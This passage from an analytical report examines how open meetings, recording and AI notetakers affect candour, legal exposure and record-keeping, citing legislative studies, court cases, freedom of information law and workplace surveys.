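Harden and Kirkland found almost no effect on any of the five measures. The estimates are precise enough to exclude large harms in most cases. In the average legislature, members introduce 2,147 bills a year, and the worst effect consistent with the data would be about 107 fewer bills passed. The results for sudden budget changes are less certain, and a few estimates suggest that open legislatures had slightly more of them. When Harden and Kirkland combined all five measures, openness was, if anything, associated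 with more compromise.

This counts against the strongest version of Elster's second point. If public meetings kept legislators from backing down, budgets should have been later and fewer bills should have passed. But Harden and Kirkland measured what legislatures produced, and members may still have become less frank with each other. The laws give people the right to attend meetings, though perhaps few do, and don't necessarily produce a word-for-word record. Legislators can also make deals elsewhere. In about a third of the 21 states, the exemption mainly protects private meetings of each party's members, where much of the bargaining may take place.

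*The Illusion of Accountability*, a later book by Kirkland and Harden, again finds that open meetings do not change how legislators behave, but links them to a larger number of organised interest groups. The people who use open meetings most may be those paid to follow them. A related study, summarised in PoliSciData's *Is More Government Transparency Worse?*, found that when legislatures exempted themselves from open-meeting rules between 1995 and 2010, investors considered the state's bonds less risky. Investors apparently thought closed debate would help a state manage its money, though this does not show that they were right.

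Television seems to have had more effect on Congress. The cable network C-SPAN began broadcasting the House of Representatives in 1979 and the Senate in 1986. Lopes summarises three studies by the economist Franklin Mixon and colleagues, who found that sessions grew by about two minutes per bill introduced in the House and four in the Senate. They also linked television to more filibusters, in which senators delay a vote by prolonging debate, and to fewer senators losing or leaving their seats.

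Longer sessions are a fairly direct result of people making more speeches for the cameras. The link with filibusters is less certain, because the growing divide between the parties also gave senators reasons to use them more. These findings concern elected politicians, who benefit from being seen in public whether or not they persuade a colleague. Few people in a lab's release meeting could expect a similar benefit from a transcript.

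### Reasons and respect in parliamentary debates

In *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004), the political scientist Jürg Steiner and colleagues tried to measure whether legislators listened to each other, which speech length and the number of bills passed don't show. They scored debates in the legislatures of Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States on how fully speakers justified their demands and how respectfully they treated each other's arguments. They then compared public debates of the whole chamber with committee meetings behind closed doors.

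Politicians gave fuller justifications in public and showed more respect in private. This fits Elster's argument well, since a speaker who has to impress people outside the room will explain his position more carefully but has little to gain from admitting that an opponent has a point.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the audience, though. Committees are smaller, and their members may have worked together for years. They also meet while a bill can still change. By the time the whole chamber debates it, the parties have usually decided how to vote, and the speeches explain those decisions. Debating in private at that stage might not make anyone more open to persuasion.

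Evidence on votes also supports the idea that an audience hardens positions. A 2018 study by Benesch and colleagues, cited by Harden and Kirkland, found that making legislators' votes more transparent led to more voting along party lines. Party discipline gives elected politicians a reason to hold firm that judges and central bankers mostly lack, because conceding a point in public may anger their party as well as make them look inconsistent.

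The first half of Elster's argument failed in the parts of Vietnam where internet access was high. Facing a larger audience, delegates asked fewer and less critical questions rather than better-argued ones. Elster's mechanism works only if listeners reward good reasons and speakers can safely give them. If a delegate's superiors dislike the question itself, phrasing it in terms of the public good does not make it safe to ask.

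The delegates were politicians, but their position resembled an employee's more than an American senator's did, because they were questioning members of the same leadership that decided whether they kept their seats. A junior evaluator who doubts a result her managers have already approved is in a milder version of that position. She has no voters to impress and, unlike a Brazilian judge, she does not have a secure post.

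## How transcripts are used in lawsuits and under freedom of information laws

An opposing lawyer reads a transcript to find remarks that will hurt the speaker's employer. If the model in the hypothetical release meeting later harmed someone, the victim's lawyer would want to use the evaluator's doubt as evidence.

### How a remark becomes evidence

An American company can normally delete its records on a routine schedule, but once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve anything that may be relevant. Its lawyers then issue a "litigation hold" telling staff not to delete that material. Mayer Brown notes that AI transcripts add to the material a hold covers. A hold would override the 120-day expiry of a Teams recording, and if a company is always facing some lawsuit, much of its archive may never expire.

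If a company loses electronic records it should have kept, a federal judge can order it to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge can also tell jurors to assume the records were unfavourable to the company, but only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them.

The rules of evidence also favour the opponent. Courts usually exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that it is true. But under the federal rules, an opponent can use what an employee said about her work against her employer. The employer cannot use the same rule to introduce its own staff's reassuring remarks. A plaintiff who wants to show only that the lab had notice of a problem does not need to prove that the evaluator was right, so the evaluator's "I might be wrong" would not keep her remark out of court.

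The lab could respond by introducing the rest of the exchange, including the engineer's answer, because the rules let a party complete a misleading extract. A full transcript therefore offers some protection against selective quotation, unlike a one-line AI summary.

### One board meeting, two records

In August 2026, the judge in the Delaware Court of Chancery case *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Lane* had both official minutes and AI transcripts of the same board meetings. The board of Empery Digital, a company that held Bitcoin, had refused to let an investor, ATG, nominate rival candidates for director.

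That February, the board had adopted a plan to deter any shareholder from acquiring 12.5% or more of the company. According to the minutes, the directors concluded that the plan would protect stockholders. According to the AI transcripts, the chairman, Ryan Lane, told them that limiting ATG's stake would make it "not worth it" for ATG to nominate a slate of candidates. He also called the plan "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position". The transcript of a March meeting includes a comment that the letter rejecting ATG's candidates "threw [in] the kitchen sink".

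Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled for ATG, mainly because the company's bylaws did not require the information that the board said was missing. Will cited the transcripts when she assessed the board's motives, though Sidley's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don't Match* (2026) points out that they did not decide the case. The parties had submitted them as joint exhibits, and nothing in her opinion suggests that anyone disputed their accuracy. The directors appealed, and Law360's *ATG Hid Alliance In Chancery Proxy Fight, Del. Justices Told* reports that they have argued their case before the Delaware Supreme Court.

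Sidley, a law firm, defends the traditional style of minutes. A board acts by majority, so a single director's comment may have influenced nobody. Directors can correct minutes before approving them. Someone who argues a position only to test it may appear, in a transcript read years later, to have believed it.

Remarks that people correct a moment later cause similar trouble. Suppose an engineer says "we never tested for that" and adds half a minute later, "sorry, we did, in March". Minutes would record the March test and omit the slip. A transcript contains both remarks, but a search for "never tested" finds only the mistaken one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings* (2026) adds that transcription errors may be hard to identify years later, when memories have faded.

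These are good reasons to prefer minutes, but editing also lets a board choose how it looks. Doug Raymond, a corporate lawyer quoted in The Star, wants minutes to have "the emphasis that the board would like". Empery's minutes had that emphasis, leaving out the chairman's point about keeping the board in place, which shareholders would have wanted to know. Replacing minutes with a transcript removes protection from people with something to hide, but also from people who are thinking aloud.

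Deleted messages also featured in the case. ATG's founder and another Empery shareholder had switched from phone calls to Signal, a messaging app, which they set to delete their messages automatically. Both blamed the switch on poor mobile reception at their homes in Miami and Manhattan. Empery asked Will to assume that the deleted messages would have shown the two men working together. She declined to rule on the deletion because it could not have changed the result. Empery's directors therefore had their words quoted against them, while their opponent faced no penalty in that ruling for the deleted messages.

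### Does an AI notetaker end legal privilege?

Legal privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. Most of the release meeting would not qualify even without a recorder, because the people there are judging test results. Recording could put privilege at risk in a meeting where, for example, the lab's lawyer advises on whether the lab must report a flaw to a regulator. If an outsider hears that advice, an opponent can argue that the lab has given up its privilege, and a transcription company with access to the recording might count as an outsider.

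No court had directly decided this question by June 2026, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. Lawyers are reasoning from three rulings about chatbots. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February, a criminal defendant had used a public version of the chatbot Claude on his own initiative to prepare 31 documents, which he then sent to his lawyer. Judge Jed Rakoff held that the documents were not protected, reasoning that Claude is not an attorney and that its privacy policy allowed disclosure to third parties.

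DLA Piper (2026) reads the decision narrowly, as a ruling on documents that a non-lawyer made with a public tool. Rakoff wrote that the answer might have been different if a lawyer had told the defendant to use Claude. BCLP's *Protecting Privilege and Confidentiality When Using AI Tools* (2026) suggests that a business version might also have changed the result, if the contract required the provider to keep data confidential and not train on it.

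The other two judges, in *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, protected the AI materials of people who represented themselves. They relied on the work-product rule, a separate protection for material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. Showing such material to an outsider ends the protection only if it makes an opponent much more likely to obtain it. The rule may help a company that records discussions of a pending case, but not one that records an ordinary release meeting, which is not preparation for litigation.

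A conversation can stay privileged even when an outside expert is present, if the lawyer needs the expert to understand the client. Mayer Brown thinks an AI notetaker fits this exception poorly because it only records. But courts have long accepted that a lawyer's secretary can take notes without ending privilege, and a tool under a strict confidentiality contract resembles a secretary more closely than a public chatbot does. The vendor's terms will probably matter more than the use of AI itself.

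A notetaker can also endanger privilege by emailing its notes to the wrong people. Arielle Patrick, a communications adviser quoted in *your AI notetaker could be your company's biggest liability* (Angelo, 2026), says she has often seen clients lose privilege this way. She gives no details of any case, so her statement is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

A December 2025 ethics opinion from the New York City Bar Association requires lawyers to get a client's consent before using AI to record a conversation. It also urges them to consider whether recording is wise and to check transcripts for accuracy. According to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Ethical Ramifications of Using AI in Attorney-Client Conversations*, the consent requirement extends an older rule against recording people without their consent. The opinion guides lawyers' conduct but does not settle what a court would treat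 as privileged.

2Civility's *When AI Notetakers Enter Your Client Meetings*, written for Illinois lawyers, warns that lawyers who know they are being recorded may be less willing to brainstorm aloud or admit weaknesses in a case. This too is a prediction, but it suggests that even people whose conversations have unusually strong legal protection expect recording to inhibit them.

### Lawsuits against the companies that make notetakers

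Most of the lawsuits over AI notetakers are about consent. Federal law generally allows recording if one participant agrees, while California requires everyone's agreement if the conversation is confidential. The best-known case, *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, began in August 2025. The plaintiffs allege that Otter recorded people without their consent and used the conversations to train its software. According to ZwillGen's *First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit*, they object that Otter's privacy policy leaves it to customers to get permission from everyone else on the call.

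In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretapping and voice-data claims against Otter.ai proceed but dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that she decided only that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter was an eavesdropper. They have not yet had to prove it. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) therefore overstates the ruling when it describes her as holding that Otter was an eavesdropper.

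The legal risk of AI recording depends heavily on whether the vendor can use the conversations for its own purposes. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that in *Ambriz v. Google*, a California federal judge ruled that an AI voice product could count as a third-party wiretap if its provider was capable of using the data for its own benefit. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports that a judge applied the same test later that year to a company that takes phone orders for Domino's. Both rulings came before trial. A vendor's right to reuse recordings could therefore weaken its defence in a wiretapping case and its customers' claims of privilege.

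Other plaintiffs have been less successful. In January 2026, an Illinois federal judge dismissed a federal wiretapping claim over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics, according to Holland & Knight (2026). *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit over AI features in Google's email, chat and meeting services. A judge dismissed it in July because the plaintiffs had neither identified any personal information the AI had accessed nor explained how it had harmed them. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

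A newer suit, *Chamberlain v. Granola*, concerns a notetaker that captures sound from the user's computer, so no bot appears on the call. The plaintiff alleges that Granola advertises this as a benefit and makes notifying other participants optional. Hidden recording can chill speech only if people suspect it, and employees who know that such tools exist have reason to be wary on every call, including those that nobody is recording.

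### Google's vanishing chats

Google prepared for lawsuits by changing what its staff wrote and how long it kept their messages. The New York Times reported in 2024 that executives sent staff a memo in September 2008, when the company faced antitrust scrutiny over a deal with Yahoo. They asked employees to avoid speculation and sarcasm, to think twice before writing about sensitive topics, and not to "comment before you have all the facts." Google also set its internal chat to delete messages after a day by default. Later training, obtained by the news site The Markup in 2020, discouraged terms such as "market" and "barriers to entry", which could matter in an antitrust case.

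Google employees' chats became an issue in three antitrust cases. In 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google had let employees decide which chats to preserve even after it had a duty to keep relevant ones. Google changed its practice that year for staff under a litigation hold. At the trial of Epic Games' lawsuit over Google's app store, Donato told jurors that they could assume the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case, and they found for Epic.

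In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. He criticised "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail" but imposed no penalty for the missing chats, because a penalty would not have affected his findings on liability. In a 2025 case about advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote that Google's handling of evidence might well deserve sanctions, but she did not need to decide because other evidence already showed that Google had broken the law.

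Google lost all three cases despite its caution, but only one of the three judges penalised it for the deletions. Lawyers elsewhere could conclude either that such caution doesn't protect a company or that deleting chats often goes unpunished. The cases concerned competition, and nobody has shown that the policy made Google's staff raise fewer safety concerns. Still, an employee who follows the advice to wait for all the facts cannot do what the evaluator did at the release meeting. A chat that is deleted the next day might let her speak more freely, but it would leave her without proof of what she said.

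### Transcripts held by public bodies

A government AI institute has to consider information requests from the public as well as lawsuits. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers recorded information in any form, including what a contractor holds on a public body's behalf. An AI transcript or summary therefore falls under the Act for as long as it exists. The Act does not require officials to record a meeting, but once someone has requested information, destroying it to prevent its release is a crime.

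A transcript covered by the Act may still be withheld. One exemption covers the development of government policy. Another applies when a senior person reasonably believes that disclosure would inhibit free and frank advice or discussion. In both cases, officials must usually weigh secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, is somewhat sceptical in published guidance of claims about a chilling effect, because civil servants should not be easily deterred from giving their views, but gives such claims more weight while a decision is still open. An official's tentative doubts about a model are therefore better protected from disclosure during the evaluation than a few years later.

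The US Freedom of Information Act exempts discussion that precedes an agency's decision. The exemption does not cover records that are 25 years old or more, and agencies generally have to release facts that they can separate from the discussion without exposing it. If the evaluator worked for a federal agency, her opinion that the number was unreliable would probably be exempt, but the fact that some runs had crashed might not be.

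Archive laws determine how long an agency must keep a record. Under a schedule issued by the US National Archives, agencies can treat a recording as an "intermediary" record if they made it only to produce detailed minutes or have fully transcribed it. They can destroy the recording once the final record exists and they no longer need it. But if an AI transcript is the main record of a decision, an agency cannot discard it as a rough draft.

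A Washington judge ruled that patients have no right to AI recordings of their medical appointments, likening the recordings to a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The case did not concern government records, but it shows that a court may treat an AI recording as a working aid rather than a finished record.

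### Did freedom of information make British officials less candid?

The main study is *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), by the political scientists Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover. They interviewed officials across government departments, surveyed people who had made requests and analysed press coverage. They found a few examples of officials writing less down, but little evidence that the Act had generally weakened advice or record-keeping. Officials often attributed changes to other causes, such as lack of time, the spread of email and a more informal style of government. Some thought they would be worse off having no record when something went wrong than having to disclose one.

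Senior figures have been much more critical. Tony Blair, whose government passed the Act, called himself a "nincompoop" for it in his memoir, partly because he thought governments need to discuss issues in confidence. Former heads of the civil service told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that the Act was inhibiting frank advice, but the committee could not conclude with any certainty that the Act had caused a chilling effect. In 2016, an independent commission recommended stronger protection for internal discussions, but the government decided not to change the law.

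The two sides may disagree partly because they have seen different things. Cabinet secretaries deal with the most sensitive decisions, whereas most officials rarely write anything that a journalist would request. Senior politicians and officials, like Greenspan, also have an interest in privacy. But interviews could miss a real effect, since civil servants have a duty to give honest advice and keep proper records, and few would want to admit neglecting it. Researchers also cannot count memos that were never written, and British government meetings have no equivalent of the Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts.

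There is evidence of individual officials avoiding the Act. The UK's Covid-19 inquiry published messages from a WhatsApp group of Scottish officials. In one, a senior civil servant, Ken Thomson, reminded colleagues that their chat was "discoverable under FOI" and told them to know where the button for clearing it was. This shows that some officials thought about disclosure as they wrote, but not that their advice got worse, because they may have said the same things in messages they expected to be deleted.

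The British research is reassuring about written advice under a law with broad exemptions. It is less informative about AI transcription, which captures remarks that an official would never have put in a memo. When a meeting is transcribed, officials no longer choose which of their remarks are written down.

### Proof that someone gave a warning

Transcripts can also help the person with less power. Clifford Chance describes the case of Lindsay Waninger, a scientist at a New Jersey engineering firm that dismissed her in a remote meeting. An AI notetaker kept recording after she left the call and sent her the transcript, in which a participant hoped her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". Waninger sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. Her claims are still allegations, but without the transcript she would probably never have known about the remark.

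A record made at the time is also more persuasive than a later recollection. In an opinion published by Delaware Courts, a judge wrote that when facts were in dispute, he generally gave more weight to evidence created at the time of the events. If the evaluator and the head of testing later disagreed about whether she had raised the crashed runs, a transcript could settle it. It would also show how her colleagues replied and who decided to go ahead.

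The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how much records can matter. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned his superiors in a memo that faulty seals could cost lives. Because the memo survived, nobody could say the danger was unknown. The night before the launch, the company's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to proceed in the cold. Their managers left the call to confer among themselves, then reversed the advice. Investigators had to reconstruct that conversation from testimony and the engineers' charts. A transcript would have shown who pressed whom to change position.

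Companies can also need such proof. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, which helped the plaintiffs argue that the directors had failed to oversee it. A lab could similarly look careless if its records showed no doubts about a dangerous model.

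A transcript helps the evaluator only if she or an investigator can obtain it. Her employer controls the file and can usually let it expire, unless it expects a lawsuit or is otherwise required to keep records. Whistleblower laws may protect her if she reports a danger, but they cannot restore a deleted transcript. Waninger had her transcript because the software sent it to her automatically.

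## What is known about AI transcription in ordinary workplaces

Nobody appears to have measured how often people disagree in work meetings before and after their employer adopts AI transcription. Researchers have instead surveyed people about recording, interviewed doctors who use AI notetakers and run experiments on workplace monitoring. The better studies suggest that a minority of people become more guarded, but they don't show whether those people hold back anything important.

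It is hard to test directly whether recording discourages objections, because researchers can only count objections in an unrecorded meeting by recording it or sitting in on it, and either could change what people say. Members of the Federal Open Market Committee spoke for 17 years believing that no transcript would survive, and a company could hardly recreate those conditions on purpose. But a company could privately ask staff about their doubts before each meeting, switch on the notetaker in a random half of meetings, and check afterwards which doubts came up.

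Some companies agree to randomised trials. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) describes one among about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm. It compares an AI chatbot that asks employees for their views with an ordinary survey and with no organised consultation. The trial tests AI as a way to collect opinions, so it doesn't show how people talk to each other when AI is taking notes.

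### What people say about recording

One widely repeated figure is that 84% of professionals change what they say when an AI notetaker is present. It probably comes from *The State of AI Meeting Notetakers 2025*, a survey by Fellow, which sells a notetaker and advertises its privacy features. Fellow does not say how many people answered, but 72% of them worked in IT or operations. Three quarters used an AI notetaker, whereas only a third of the workers in the law firm's survey that KEYT published had been in a meeting with one, so Fellow's respondents were not typical. The figure would also count someone who swears less or stops gossiping about a customer the same as an evaluator who keeps quiet about crashed test runs.

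Korn Ferry's *Are You Recording This?*, an article from an executive recruitment firm, repeats the 84% figure without a source. Peter McDermott, who heads the firm's corporate affairs practice, says people are "in presentation mode" because they are thinking about who will read the transcript. He recalls a director who asked a board to pause its recording before he read out a statement. According to Korn Ferry, leaders worry most about losing spontaneous thought and the willingness to challenge ideas. Its consultants hear from many executives, but these are impressions, and nobody measured whether people challenged ideas less often when they were recorded.

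*Recorded Work Meetings and Algorithmic Tools* (Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann, 2021) reports interviews with 50 professionals in the United States, China and Germany, conducted before AI notetakers became common. One of the most common reactions was that recording makes people less candid, especially if software will evaluate the meeting. Some interviewees welcomed this because they thought people would consider their words more carefully. Most were comfortable with tools that help employees learn, though many objected to using them in performance reviews. But all 50 were early adopters of technology who had held management roles, and some were guessing how they would react to tools they had never used.

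Patients are more divided about AI notetakers in medical appointments. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) reports a survey of people in the waiting room of a British fracture clinic. Of the 54 who answered, 30% said they would be less open about their concerns if AI was listening, and 44% disagreed. Again, respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and fractures are a less sensitive subject than many other medical problems.

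People's willingness to be recorded depends partly on what will happen to the recording. In *AutoMeet* (2025), a survey of 41 people in automotive engineering, most would accept recording if the company used the file only to produce minutes and then deleted it. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* reports that 81.6% of patients would consent to AI recording of an appointment after a basic explanation, but only 55.3% would once they heard about data storage and the companies involved. Employees may therefore be comfortable with an AI notetaker partly because they do not know where its files go.

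### Doctors, students and monitored workers

In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto who had used AI to take notes during appointments, and watched five of them at work. Seven of the 17 suspected that the tool made some patients reconsider what to disclose. One patient with a sensitive problem asked his doctor to turn it off even after the doctor had promised to delete the recording. The doctors could only notice patients who objected or visibly hesitated, so they may have missed quieter self-censorship. They may also have imagined some that was not there.

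The closest thing to a comparison of the same people with and without recording comes from medical teaching. Crook, Javadzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Small-Group Teaching*, studied 33 students in London who discussed fictional patients online in groups of two to four. A teacher recorded only the second half of each session. Of the 31 students who filled in a questionnaire, 25 said recording had no impact. Two of the other six kept their cameras off, and four said they felt self-conscious or daunted, or thought more about their answers. Four students felt less comfortable in the recorded half and one felt more comfortable, but the difference was not statistically significant.

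Like the evaluator, these students had to reason aloud before they knew the answer. But Crook and colleagues did not count how often anyone spoke or disagreed. The recorded half also always came second, when the groups had warmed up, and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. In research on recorded lectures, *Lights, camera, active!* notes a common concern that recording reduces participation, but its own data cover teachers' attitudes, not how often students speak.

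Experiments on workplace monitoring have better designs but are further from the subject. *Algorithmic versus Human Surveillance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) found that people complained more and performed worse when they thought they were being monitored by AI rather than by a person. One of the tasks was a group brainstorm, which is fairly close to a meeting. But the study compared AI with a human monitor, and most meetings without an AI notetaker have no monitor.

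An experiment on AI advice fits the career-concerns models well. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers sorted items into categories with the help of AI recommendations. Workers who knew that a human resources specialist could see how often they relied on the AI relied on it about 26% of the time, compared with 30.5% in the other group. They also made more mistakes, even though the specialist could see their accuracy too. Like the weak voters in Fehrler and Hughes's model, they passed up useful information because accepting it might make them look less able. The effect was small, and a recommendation on a screen is easier to ignore than a colleague's argument.

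The evidence that monitoring makes people work better is weaker. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, randomly assigned digital surveillance to workers in an online labour market and found no significant effect on average. Workers produced less when the employer did not explain why it had introduced or removed the surveillance. The psychologist Cornelius König reviewed studies of electronic monitoring and found little sign that it improved performance, according to Scientific American. However, most of this research concerns individual tasks. Monitoring may have a different effect on how people prepare for a discussion with expert colleagues, which was the source of the discipline effect at the Fed.

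The studies that describe self-censorship most vividly are also the least general. In *I, Robot?* (2025), an author who speaks through a communication device logged everything they said with it for seven months. They noticed themselves self-censoring more during the first two weeks, and once switched to an old notes app to complain about a neighbour without leaving a record. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) reports that domestic workers in Britain felt less free to make decisions in homes with AI cameras, because employers could review the footage and logs at any time. Some feared that a break or a missed alert would look like laziness. Like junior employees, these workers had no control over the record, but they worried more about what they did than what they said.

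People often stay silent for reasons unrelated to recording. *Walking the Plank* describes a laboratory experiment in which a research assistant tested a possibly unsafe bench. Of the 28 participants who were concerned, 16 said nothing. If silence is that common anyway, researchers who studied only meetings with AI notetakers could easily blame the software for silence it didn't cause.

### Speaking for the summariser

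People who know that AI will summarise a meeting may tailor what they say to influence the summary. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, call this AI summarisation optimisation, by analogy with search engine optimisation. A speaker can use phrases such as "key takeaway" that match the headings of a typical summary, repeat a point, or make it near the start or end of the meeting. One example is "What matters here is the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun."

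At the release meeting, a manager who wants to launch on time could open with "Key takeaway: sabotage is at 0.4%, well under our limit" and repeat it at the end. The evaluator might raise her doubt halfway through, without a phrase like that to flag it, and finish with "I might be wrong." Even if nobody in the room is fooled, colleagues who read only the summary may learn that the model passed but not that she questioned the result.

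Evron and Schneier cite research showing that language models give too much weight to the start and end of a transcript and to sentences that already sound like a summary. Granola, a notetaker company, likewise acknowledges in *Automated meeting summaries* that software may flag a topic because it comes up often, not because it is important. Speakers could therefore use these tendencies to influence a summary. Nobody has measured how often they do, but Alex Dukhovny, an executive at a communications company, says in Barry's *When AI Attends Every Meeting, What Effect Does it Have?* that workers learn to drop in keywords so that they appear in the summary.

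The same habit can be used honestly. FreeAcademy, a training site, tells managers to say "Decision:" aloud before stating what the group has decided, so that the AI records it clearly. The evaluator could say, "Open risk: crashed runs may count as passes. Action: recount before release." Her doubt would be more likely to reach people who missed the call. But she would have to turn a hunch into something like a formal objection, which is harder for a junior person to raise and harder to withdraw when the engineer gives a good answer.

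The defences that Evron and Schneier describe include software that gives more weight to some speakers because of their role, or that favours consensus over how forcefully someone speaks. Either would make it harder for a manager to plant a slogan that nobody else supports, but could also leave a junior employee's lone objection out of the summary.

### Words in the wrong mouth

AI notetakers also make mistakes about who said what. According to Granola, accuracy falls when people have similar voices or talk over each other, or when the audio is poor. People often talk over each other in heated disagreements, so the software may be least reliable when it matters most who said what. If it swapped the speakers at the release meeting, the notes would show the evaluator assuring everyone that an earlier step had filtered out the crashes.

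The Toronto doctors saw several errors of this kind. One patient mentioned that his wife's leg hurt, and the software put her pain in his notes. Another mentioned heartburn in passing, and the software listed it as the main diagnosis. All 17 doctors described having to find and correct mistakes. One said that when a note contained something he didn't recognise, it was about equally likely that he had missed the remark or that the software had made it up.

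A doctor attends the conversation and reviews the note before filing it, but in many companies nobody checks the transcript. The people who rely on it most were absent, so they cannot spot errors. Five of the doctors also felt they remembered appointments less well when software took the notes. If that happens in meetings too, even attendees may struggle to correct the record a month later.

tl;dv, another notetaker company, warns that a wrong attribution can produce a record that looks authoritative, and that recording can affect trust in internal meetings, particularly between people of unequal power. This is plausible, but there seems to be no measurement of how such errors affect trust between colleagues. They could give people another reason to stay quiet, since even a careful speaker cannot prevent the software from misquoting her. They could also make a transcript less frightening,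 because a speaker can more credibly say that she never made the remark. That defence would weaken as the software improves.

### How AI transcripts differ from the Fed's

Direct evidence is scarce, so the Fed is still the best guide to how transcripts affect experts making decisions together. Ordinary AI transcripts differ from the Fed's in at least four ways, most of which should strengthen the chilling effect.

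| | Fed transcript | Typical AI transcript | Likely chilling effect, compared with the Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | About five years | Minutes | Stronger |
| Main readers | The public | Colleagues and managers | Stronger for junior staff, weaker for people who mainly fear publicity |
| Search | Only after publication | Immediate, often across many meetings | Stronger |
| Coverage | Formal committee meetings | Any call, including small talk | Probably stronger, though familiarity may offset some of it |

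Without a delay, people can read the evaluator's doubt before a recount shows whether she was right. In Prat's model, that pushes advisers towards the expected answer. After five years, readers usually know how things turned out, and many of the people who could have promoted or dismissed the speaker have moved on.

Most employees worry more about managers seeing a recording than about the public seeing it. Mauren Wolff and Cornelia Niessen of FAU presented 886 people with scenarios about electronic monitoring, according to the university's notice *Article published* (2025). Participants reported more anxiety about evaluation, and accepted the system less, when managers had access to the data. The workplaces were imagined, but the result suggests that limiting managers' access could help even if the recording continued. Chief executives have more to fear from newspapers, so an internal transcript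 should inhibit them less than a public one.

Search makes people more likely to find a particular remark. In Vietnam, publicity made delegates more cautious only where many people were likely to look at their pages. The archive can also be large. Barry points out that Slack, a workplace messaging service that now offers AI meeting notes, keeps data from paid accounts indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit.

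FOMC members always knew which of their conversations were formal meetings, and the governors could talk more freely the day before. AI transcription can also capture conversation before the agenda starts and after most people have left. *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (Stoller, 2026) describes notetakers that stayed on a call after their owners had gone, recorded the remaining employees' gossip and emailed it to the whole team. In the law firm's survey that KEYT published, 18.8% of workers had later discovered that someone had recorded or transcribed a meeting or call without their knowledge, so workers have some reason to be wary of hidden notetakers.

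The amount of recording could also have the opposite effect. An employee who spends 20 hours a week on transcribed calls can't prepare every sentence, and may reasonably assume that nobody will read most of the transcripts. None of Crook's students watched more than a minute of the recording of their session in the following six months, although more than half had said they were likely to watch it.

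### What recording may improve

The clearest benefit is to people who miss a meeting. A colleague in another time zone can read an exchange about crashed runs and reply that a filter was switched off last week. *Evidence-based recommendations for recorded-meetings policies* (Carradini, Getchell and colleagues, 2024) lists faster sharing and searchable information among the advantages of recording, and difficulty discussing sensitive issues among the drawbacks. The benefit shrinks if people skip meetings because they expect to read the notes. The colleague who knew about the filter would then answer hours later, perhaps after the decision.

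Recording might also help quieter people be heard and get credit for their ideas. ASAE's *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026), a guide for associations, warns that junior members may speak less when recorded, but says people in less hierarchical cultures often see recording as a way to make meetings fairer. *Power Dynamics in Meetings*, by Read AI, which sells a notetaker, analysed 159,870 meetings and found that managers spoke only about 3% more than other employees, and women about 9% more than men, after adjusting for the number of people in each group.

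These figures are weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because every meeting in the study had the software running. Read AI compares its results with older research on other meetings, and acknowledges that organisations that adopt such tools may already have had more balanced discussions. It also measured how long people talked, not whether they objected to anything, so a junior employee reading out a long status report would make a meeting look more equal.

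In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026), a study of 28 people, speaking time was more balanced in the groups that had an AI agent giving feedback on participation. This suggests that software can change how people share a conversation, but the study was too small to estimate the effect precisely, and ordinary notetakers don't give such feedback. According to *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026), tools for balancing speaking time generally do not change who has to voice a socially risky point. An evaluator could have as much time as everyone else and still not want to say that a number is wrong.

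People's reports that their meetings improved need as much caution as reports that they got worse. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), a laboratory study of 68 people, an AI co-host led participants to rate their meetings more highly but did not improve their behaviour.

The Toronto doctors described a benefit that might carry over more directly. Ten of the 17 said they could listen better because they no longer had to type, and ten said patients understood more because the doctors had to explain their reasoning aloud for the software. In many offices a junior employee takes the notes, and may find it easier to join the discussion if software takes them instead. But the doctors did not say everything in front of patients. One told a patient that her lump needed investigation, but waited until she had left to record that it was large, fixed to the chest and concerning.

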